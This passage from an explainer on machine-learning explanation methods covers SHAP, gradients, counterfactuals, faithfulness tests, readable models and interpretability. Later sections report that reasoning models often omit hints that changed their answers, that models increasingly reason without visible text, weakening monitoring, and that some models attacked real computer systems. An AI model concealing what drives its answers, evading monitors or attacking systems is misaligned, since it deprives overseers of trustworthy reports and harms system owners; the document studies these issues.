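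Much of the trust in SHAP rests on this proof, but the proof applies only once someone has defined *v*(*S*), and most models can't run with a feature missing. Retraining the model on every subset of features is impractical with as many features as Prime Video uses, so SHAP instead averages the output over values that the missing features might have had. Kernel SHAP, its general-purpose version, samples the subsets and fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, with closeness weights chosen to yield Shapley values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which compares the mathematical properties of these methods, Kernel SHAP can lose some of its guarantees when the sample is finite. TreeSHAP, a version for decision trees, keeps them exactly, so it would suit Prime Video's model.

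It is less clear which values the missing features "might have had". If SHAP draws them independently of the known features, the model will score some impossible commits, such as one that changes a single line across forty files. If SHAP draws them according to the correlations in the data, a feature the model never uses can receive a share. In the example, the number of authors would no longer get 0 if files with many authors also tend to have many recent changes, since knowing one would help predict the other. Both versions are called SHAP, and a bar chart of the results may not show which one was used.

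### Input gradients: the effect of a tiny change

For a neural network, gradients can explain a prediction with less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to explain image classifiers. They took the network's score for a class such as "dog" and ran one backward pass, which gives the score's gradient for every pixel at once. They ignored the gradients' signs and, in colour images, kept the largest of the three gradients at each pixel, one for each colour channel. The result is a saliency map, a picture that is brightest where a small change would affect the score most.

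The reasoning resembles LIME's. Close to the image *I*₀, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels,

*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀,

so the weights *w* indicate which pixels matter there. LIME estimates its weights from thousands of samples, while a gradient comes from a single point.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose that predicted risk climbs until a file reaches 1,000 lines and then levels off. For a file of 5,000 lines the gradient for size is zero, even though the size accounts for much of the high score. Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline input *x̄*, such as a black image, to the real input *x*:

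IG(*i*) = (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̄* + α(*x* − *x̄*))/∂*xᵢ* dα.

Like Shapley values, these scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and a different baseline gives different scores. Gradient-based scores don't help with Prime Video's boosted trees, because the trees' output is flat between jumps and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that flips the output

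A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output, ideally the smallest such change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the standard example is an applicant who failed to get a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The EU's Court of Justice suggested this kind of explanation in CK's case.

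To find a counterfactual *x*′ with the desired output *y*′, the method holds the model fixed and adjusts the input:

argmin over *x*′, max over λ, of [ λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′) ].

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises moving far from the original. The procedure raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals for the same case.

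The explanation depends heavily on the choice of distance *d*. The 2017 paper tried the method on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With a plain squared distance, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6. A better distance divides each change by how much that feature usually varies and adds up the absolute values. With this distance, the method mostly left the grade average alone and changed the exam score.

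For the black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which is evidence that their scores depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way of changing the result.

The defect predictor has the same problem. Suppose the team flags files that score above 0.50, and that an unknown feature has a typical value. With fewer recent changes the file would score 0.30, and with a smaller size it would score 0.40. Either is enough to clear the flag, so a programmer who sees only one counterfactual won't learn about the other. The programmer may also be unable to change one feature without affecting the rest. Images pose another problem because the smallest change that flips the label is often noise that people can barely see.

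### Testing faithfulness by deletion

Running the model once is enough to check a counterfactual. An attribution is harder to check because nobody knows what the model really relied on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, go further and argue that most models do not compute feature scores when making a prediction, so a post-hoc method has nothing definite to recover and can only offer a rationalization.

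The usual substitute for a ground truth is a deletion test. The tester removes the features that the attribution ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the output falls. If it falls further than it does after removing random features, the attribution has identified something that affects the output. For the defect predictor, deleting recent changes and then size lowers the risk from 0.80 to 0.30 and then 0.10. Deleting them in the opposite order lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40 and then 0.10. The first ranking scores better because the risk falls faster. A related test keeps only the top-ranked features and checks whether the prediction stays about the same.

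These tests rest on assumptions that can fail:

- The replacement has to stand for absence. A black patch on an X-ray is also a visible object, and "zero authors" is an odd fact about a file.
- The model has to treat damaged inputs much as it treats ordinary ones. A network may respond to a half-deleted image in ways that reveal nothing about whole images.
- The features must not stand in for each other. If a model flags any file that is either very large or very old, deleting one property of a file that has both changes nothing, and the test will wrongly suggest that neither matters.

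One variant, Remove and Retrain, retrains the model without the deleted features, so the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. But the result describes a new model, which may have learned to use other features. Deletion tests also favour attribution methods that work by deletion. They are most useful for rejecting bad attributions, and a good result still depends on how the tester filled the gaps.

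Judging attributions by eye cannot replace testing whether they match the model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained image classifiers with an extra penalty that pushed their attributions onto the object in the picture. The share of attribution on the object rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but these more plausible attributions were not reliably more faithful in tests that altered the input.

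### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers once judged saliency maps largely by their appearance. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this could be very misleading. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. It used a large network trained on photographs and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The second test shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, so they had learned nothing about what the images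 showed.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients as it works backward through the network, and its maps barely changed when the parameters were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model.

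The integrated gradients map for the photograph of a bird still showed a recognisable bird after several blocks of the network had become random. However, the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed, which a person looking at the map could easily have missed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the images. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one of them determined the label. An image with a single object may therefore be a poor test, since even an untrained network's map tends to outline that object. The 2018 experiments still showed that a convincing map can be nearly independent of the model, but they do not settle which methods to avoid. A method that passes responds to the model but may still describe it incorrectly.

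### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They minded when the methods differed on the top features, the order of those features, or whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Different scores alone didn't bother them, since the methods use different scales.

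The researchers then measured disagreement among LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. One dataset contained 4,937 criminal defendants, described by seven features and labelled as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated at 0.90 when they scored whole patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, correlated at 0.001 on single pixels.

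In 86% of the answers to a follow-up survey question about how to resolve disagreements between explanations, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding. The survey had 24 or 25 participants (the paper gives both numbers). Explanations of defect predictions disagree in much the same way.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. For the file of 5,000 lines, a gradient of zero and a large Shapley value are both correct, since the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and the Shapley value measures a contribution relative to the average prediction. However, both appear as a bar labelled "importance", so readers can mistake them for the same measurement.

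More recent work warns against the opposite mistake of trusting explanations because they agree. Schuster and Boge treat agreement as a good sign only when each method gives stable results on closely related cases, and they note that all the methods may still share an error. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that meet the usual mathematical requirements tend to produce similar attributions. Two such methods may agree because of their shared assumptions, so their agreement adds little evidence about the model.

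### Impossibility results

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, it is unsafe to infer from a positive attribution that raising the feature would raise the output, though people often do. The class consists of methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. A linear method gives each feature the score it would get on its own whenever the model adds up separate effects.

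Scores that satisfy completeness may not show how changing a feature would change the prediction. Suppose a model predicts risk from file size alone, and the predicted risk averages 0.10 but is 0.80 for a file of 500 lines. Completeness requires the feature scores to add up to the difference, so size must receive 0.70. It receives that score whether the risk is still rising at 500 lines or has already started to fall, so a programmer can't tell from the score whether a shorter file would be safer.

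The general theorem treats the question as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature near this input or that it falls. Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each for the worst possible model. For any test that uses only a complete and linear attribution,

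specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip is as good as the attribution at telling whether the model's output rises or falls near the input. The proof starts with a model that rises or falls as required near the input, then changes it elsewhere, among the baseline examples, until the attribution equals any chosen number. Rising and falling models can therefore receive identical scores. The proof applies only to model families flexible enough to allow these changes, such as ordinary neural networks, and so excludes linear models.

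Attributions might work better on real models than in the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained 10 networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and picked 20 test examples from each dataset. They then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. To find the true answers, they varied the feature by up to 10% of its range and reran the network. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

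The proposed alternative is to test the model directly by running it many times. In one calculation, about 20,000 runs would be enough to determine whether small changes to 10 pixels affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. This is practical for a small classifier but takes a lot of compute for a large one, and the compute needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

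In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that no importance ranking of correlated features can match each model, stay the same when the model is retrained and order every feature without ties. If income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and the next a model that relies mainly on the ratio, so a ranking that matches both models has to flip. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. Averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models reduced the flips to below 1%, but meant reporting ties.

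This result concerns rankings for a whole model, and it doesn't imply that SHAP misdescribes any particular one. If an engineer wants to know why this model flagged a commit, it hardly matters that a retrained model might have had another reason. It matters more to a rejected loan applicant, whose official reason could depend on a random seed, and to a scientist who hopes that the ranking reflects the world. (The paper also summarises Bilodeau's theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

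### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain its answer in plain English, either by reasoning before it answers or by justifying the answer afterwards. The explanation is also output from the model, so it is not guaranteed to describe the computation that produced the answer. For example, Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 did not match how it computed the sum.

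In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that change their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the team checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and they corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and R1's in 39%. When the hint was information that the model was not supposed to have, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

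This design avoids much of the ground-truth problem, because the experimenters planted the influence and could see the answer change. Both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Models can also answer this kind of question without writing much down. Written reasoning should be more informative when a task is too hard to do without it. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

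A hint that appears in the reasoning is a useful lead, but one that doesn't appear may still have decided the answer. A fluent account can persuade readers in either case. As with an attribution, the way to check is to remove the suspected influence and run the model again.

### What a reader can infer

| Explanation | Reasonable inference | Inference to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Roughly how the output responds when parts of this input are missing, provided that the fit is good and a second run agrees | The model treats other cases in the same way |
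| Shapley value | How much of the gap between this prediction and the chosen baseline falls to the feature | Raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output |
| Input gradient | Which way the output moves after a very small change | A feature with a gradient of zero contributed nothing |
| Counterfactual | This exact change would flip this model's output | Features that it leaves alone are irrelevant |
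| Written reasons | Which influences are worth testing | Those influences had an effect, and nothing else did |

Someone who has a specific question and can run the model is usually better off running it than reading an explanation. For example, an engineer who wonders whether a flagged commit would pass if it were split in two can score the two halves. Attributions and written reasons are more useful to an engineer who has no idea what to try, because they narrow 28 features to a short list of things to change and score again.

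## Is it better to build a readable model or to explain an opaque one?

An attribution or a counterfactual gives only a partial view of an opaque model, and checking it usually means running the model again. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions people should avoid this problem by building a model they can read. The argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and people could use it in place of the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.
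2. People who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them, so they can't trust the model either.
3. In decisions about bail, medical treatment or credit, a mistake can do serious harm, so people need a model they can trust.
4. A readable model is usually about as accurate as an opaque one, so little is lost by using it.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin is right about explanations that are simplified models, such as the weighted sum that LIME fits around a prediction. But a counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000", can be exactly true because it describes only a small part of the model's behaviour. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change may not be the easiest one for the applicant. One person would find it easier to save money and another to get a better-paid job, and the lender rarely knows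 which is easier for a given applicant.

Rudin illustrates why imperfect explanations undermine trust with a hypothetical explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time. But anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a given case, though it is harder to notice when they agree for different reasons.

Rudin thinks this happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered even after controlling for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If risk falls with age along a curve, a straight line will fit badly, and a feature correlated with age, such as race, can account for some of the error. ProPublica's model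 could therefore give weight to race even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

### Do high stakes favour readable models?

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and choosing advertisements. In a high-stakes decision, even one false alarm or missed case may be too many.

Readable models also have practical advantages. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which people enter by hand. If they mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. The score also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know the score leaves this out, though they would easily notice the omission in a list of three rules.

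Still, COMPAS illustrates the harm of secrecy better than the harm of complexity. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could read the model if its owner published it. Another of Rudin's examples has the same problem. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. The model was secret, so outsiders couldn't find out what went wrong, and nobody knows whether a simpler model would have done better.

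High stakes can also favour the opaque model. If it is more accurate, a hospital that rejects it will make more mistakes, and some of them may be fatal. Rudin's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that readable models are about as accurate as opaque ones.

### The supposed trade-off with accuracy

Many researchers assume that more interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA's 2016 call for proposals for its explainable AI programme included a chart showing accuracy falling smoothly as models became easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data and had no units on its axes.

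Rudin's experience was different on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and in its own assumptions, and trying again. In 2018, FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Readable models performed just as well, and one won a prize.

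For COMPAS, Rudin offers a replacement that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of both correct and incorrect predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by solving

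min over *f* in *F* of [ share of training cases that *f* gets wrong + λ × size(*f*) ],

where *F* is the set of possible rule lists and size(*f*) is the number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 where five would do. Comparing a modern neural network with a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 therefore makes the trade-off look worse than it is.

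Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate readable models. A single dataset often allows many models that are almost equally accurate but make different predictions. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. In symbols,

*R*(ε) = { *f* : error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + ε },

where ε is the loss of accuracy that people will accept. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

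This hypothesis is plausible but not certain, and it is most likely to hold where chance plays a large part in the outcome, as with rearrests and loan defaults. No model can predict such outcomes very well, so many will come close to the best. An uncomfortable consequence is that equally accurate models may disagree about the same person. The list above predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but another equally accurate list might predict that he won't. Rudin sees the abundance of models as an advantage because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them, but the man's prediction would then depend on their choice.

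### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a mid-1990s project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients.

Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk of death for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

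The project also tested a system that learned readable rules. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, the misleading pattern Lipton describes. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, so fewer of them died.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they didn't know what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had made the same mistake about asthma but let them correct it by changing one weight.

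Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a more accurate kind of readable model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions:

*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

Here E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, and *g* converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. β₀ is the baseline. Each *fⱼ* is a curve that shows how many points one feature adds or subtracts, and each *fᵢⱼ* is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

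A baseline of −2.2 points corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds 0.35 points, raising the risk to about 14%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least another point, raising it to about 30% or more. A doctor can follow every step with the graphs and a calculator.

The data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The training procedure fitted the individual curves first, then searched the 1,035 possible pairs for those that explained the remaining error, and kept 10. Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. These are the AUC scores:

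| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (opaque) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The table doesn't include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the additive model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project.

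The new model also learned that asthma lowers risk, and its asthma graph made this obvious. A doctor could delete the graph or redraw it so that asthma raises risk. Each graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the predictions overall. Other graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

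Test scores can't confirm that such a repair is right. The test patients came from the same hospitals, where those with asthma died less often, so the repaired model would probably score slightly worse. The reason to prefer it is medical knowledge about what would happen to asthma patients without intensive care.

The case is also weaker evidence against post-hoc explanation than people often assume. The researchers could have changed the asthma entry for every patient, rerun the neural network and seen the predicted risk fall. They could have done the same for all 46 features. But asthma might have lowered the predicted risk for some patients and raised it for others, and an average would have hidden that. The additive model's 46 curves and 10 heat maps are the whole model, so they would show any such differences.

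### How far the accuracy results carry

The medical results support Rudin, but they are more than a decade old. Barbiero and colleagues wrote in 2025 that interpretable models now perform comparably to deep neural networks, citing work from 2018 to 2022. Lobet and Chiaromonte wrote in 2026 that the predictive power of linear models is "rather limited", especially on data that isn't in tables. The two claims are compatible, because linear models are only one kind of interpretable model, and additive models can fit curved relationships that linear models can't.

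Prime Video's commit model uses the sort of meaningful, structured data on which Rudin expects readable models to do well, yet logistic regression scored far lower than boosted trees. The gap is too large to ignore, but logistic regression is a weak representative of readable models. It can't learn that risk jumps above a certain nesting depth, or that two features are dangerous only together. The score also depends strongly on where the team set the threshold for a flag, because only about 5% of the commits were risky. An additive model or an optimised rule list would be a fairer test.

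Size also limits how readable a model can be. The hospital-return data had 3,956 features, and the additive model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read. Caruana and colleagues therefore showed only the six largest terms for each of three patients. For one patient, who had received several chemotherapy drugs, six terms added about 1.54 points, which multiplied the odds of returning by nearly five. Such a list resembles a post-hoc attribution, but it contains the actual values the model added to make its prediction.

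Readable models can also benefit from explanations. Leblanc argues that the two approaches complement each other, because reading a model doesn't reveal everything about it, such as which training examples influenced it most or what the data looked like. The statistician Francis Anscombe, for example, constructed four datasets with very different shapes that produce almost the same fitted line. Someone also can't certify that a model is fair by reading it, since a seemingly neutral feature such as a postcode may carry information about ethnicity.

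Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban a black box whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would make organisations report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule seems more practical, because nobody would have to prove that an equally good readable model exists before looking for one. Buyers would also learn how much accuracy, if any, they gain by accepting an opaque model. For a bank or hospital with a table of named features, trying a good readable model first takes little effort compared with the harm a flawed decision can do.

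### Images, language and program code

This advice doesn't extend to images, language or program code. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. No short list of rules can translate a document or write a program, and no readable model does either nearly as well as a large neural network.

Rudin is more hopeful about images. In one design, a network compares parts of a photograph with typical parts it found in its training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, then adds up the similarities to choose a species. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on, and the comparisons determine the answer. But a neural network still computes the similarities, so a person who sees that it matched two heads can't tell whether it matched their shape, their colour or the background.

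Lobet and Chiaromonte propose a network that chooses a separate set of weights for each image and then makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the pixels:

prediction = *a* + Σ *πᵢ*(*x*) × *zᵢ*,

where *zᵢ* is a pixel and *πᵢ*(*x*) is the weight that the network gives it in image *x*. The weights are a faithful explanation of the final sum, though not of how the network chose them. In tests on artificial images where the relevant pixels were known, a simple version classified the images accurately while its weights picked out the right objects little better than chance. A better design for the part that produces the weights fixed much of this. Building an explanation into the prediction is therefore not enough to make it meaningful.

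### Looking inside the network

Where no readable substitute exists, researchers can try to understand the opaque model itself. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer a trained network into parts that people can understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in three stages. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. Anthropic's study of how Claude adds 36 and 59 is an example.

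LIME and similar methods try to match a model's outputs, whereas mechanistic explanations should also match its intermediate steps. If researchers could explain every part of a network this way, they would make an opaque model readable without replacing it, and Rudin's objection would no longer apply. Finding the right parts is difficult. Layers are a natural place to start, but one computation may spread across several of them. Gauderis and colleagues warn that researchers who divide a network badly can describe each piece correctly and still not understand the whole. They propose searching for the simplest description that is enough to reconstruct each part within a chosen margin of error.

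Some methods are designed only to read particular information from the network. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its computation. The original lens averages gradients over many positions in the text, including some that add mostly noise. The new version groups similar internal states, fits a separate map to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In the team's tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning, though the researchers describe this finding as preliminary.

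Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team mainly aimed to understand fully how neural networks work, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

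Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside the model.

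Lindsey says that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, but that translating its internal activity into text has been more successful. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in everyday use, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Rudin's worry about trusting an explanation that may be wrong applies to these monitors too, but these models have no readable alternative.

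## What can people learn from a trained model?

Scientists who train a model often care less about the model than about whatever it predicts. If a network can tell from a molecule's structure whether it kills bacteria, it has picked up a regularity in chemistry, and chemists would like to know what that regularity is. The route from the model to that knowledge has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict one quantity from others, and check that it beats chance on cases it hasn't seen.
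2. Explain the model, to find out which inputs its predictions depend on.
3. Turn the explanation into a hypothesis about the subject, in terms that make sense without the model.
4. Test the hypothesis on evidence that the model didn't supply, such as an experiment, a proof or data from elsewhere.

*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) uses polyhedra, solid shapes with flat faces, as a toy example. Suppose a model learns to predict a shape's number of faces from its vertices, edges, volume and surface area. A good explanation would show that the prediction doesn't depend on volume or surface area, and that it rises by one with each extra edge and falls by one with each extra vertex. A mathematician could then hypothesise that faces = edges − vertices + 2. This formula works for a cube, which has 12 edges, 8 vertices and 6 faces,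 but mathematicians needed a proof to establish it for every convex polyhedron, because no number of examples could.

### Two models, two causes

The fourth step is necessary because, as Schuster and Boge point out, most explanation methods aim to show how a model works, not how the world works. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can therefore suggest a false belief about the world, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective.

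Correlated features can mislead people even when the records are accurate. Suppose a company has data on 1,000 code files. Of these, 495 have both deeply nested code and long functions, 495 have neither, five have only deep nesting, and five have only long functions. About 70% of the files with both properties have caused an outage, compared with 10% of the files with neither. One training run produces model A, which predicts a 70% risk for any deeply nested file and 10% for any other. Another run produces model B, which predicts the same risks based on long functions instead of nesting.

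The models make the same prediction for 990 of the files. If the company flags every file above 50%, exactly one model is right on each of the other ten, so their accuracy can differ by at most one percentage point, and it is equal if each model is right on five.

The two models' explanations are completely different. The average prediction is 40%, so for a file with deeply nested code and long functions, model A's Shapley values are 30 percentage points for nesting and 0 for function length, and model B's are 0 and 30. A programmer who read model A's explanation would start flattening nested code, while one who read model B's would start splitting up functions.

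These scores assume that SHAP fills in missing features independently of the known ones. If it follows the correlations in the data instead, both features get about 15 points in both models. That hides which feature each model uses, and it still doesn't reveal which one causes outages. There are at least three possibilities:

| What really causes the outages | Risk after flattening the nesting only | Risk after splitting the functions only |
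|---|---|---|
| Deep nesting | 10% | 70% |
| Long functions | 70% | 10% |
| Something else, such as the age of the code | 70% | 70% |

Apart from the ten unusual files, the records fit every row equally well. To settle the matter, the company could take files with both properties, flatten the nesting in a random half of them, leave all the functions long and count the outages. Model A predicts that the flattened files will have far fewer outages, and model B predicts no difference. Schuster and Boge similarly conclude that SHAP doesn't generally establish causes but can sometimes identify candidates that an experiment could confirm.

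An explanation's faithfulness to the model matters less for discovery than for justifying a decision. A chemist whose hypothesis survives an experiment has learned something, even if the explanation that prompted it was wrong about the model. Schuster and Boge mention formulas that researchers find with a network's help. These formulas may misrepresent how the network works and still capture the structure of the subject. A successful experiment is therefore weak evidence that the explanation was faithful.

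### A conjecture about knots

In mathematics the final test can be a proof, so the main example in Davies and colleagues' paper is unusually clear-cut. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same no matter how the loop is bent. Some invariants come from algebra and others from the geometry of the space around the knot. The team, which included mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney and researchers at DeepMind, suspected an undiscovered link between the two kinds.

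They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature, a whole number from the algebraic side, from about a dozen geometric measurements. On knots it hadn't seen, the network was right 78% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, and it was never wrong by more than 2. To find out which measurements mattered, the team averaged the size of the gradients over the whole dataset:

*r*(*i*) = (1/|*X*|) × Σ |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|.

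Here *X* is the set of knots, *L* is the network's error on one knot and *xᵢ* is one measurement. Three measurements stood out, all describing the shape of the region close to the knot. The team then trained a new network on those three alone, and it did about as well as the original. This showed that the three measurements carried the information needed for the prediction, whether or not the gradients had described the first network correctly.

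The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a single quantity, which they called the natural slope:

slope(*K*) = Re(*λ*/*μ*).

The numbers *μ* and *λ* measure a trip around the knot's strand and a trip along it, and Re takes the real part of a complex number. A straight line fitted to the slope predicted the signature with 78% accuracy, so the slope contained everything the network had found. The signature σ was roughly half the slope. The team conjectured that the knot's volume limits the gap between them, for some constants *c*₁ and *c*₂:

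|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c*₁ × vol(*K*) + *c*₂.

Several large datasets, sampled in different ways, supported this conjecture, but it was false. The team constructed about 36,000 knots from braids of a special form in order to break it, and some of them did. The mathematicians then found and proved a corrected version:

|2σ(*K*) − slope(*K*)| ≤ *c* × vol(*K*) × inj(*K*)⁻³.

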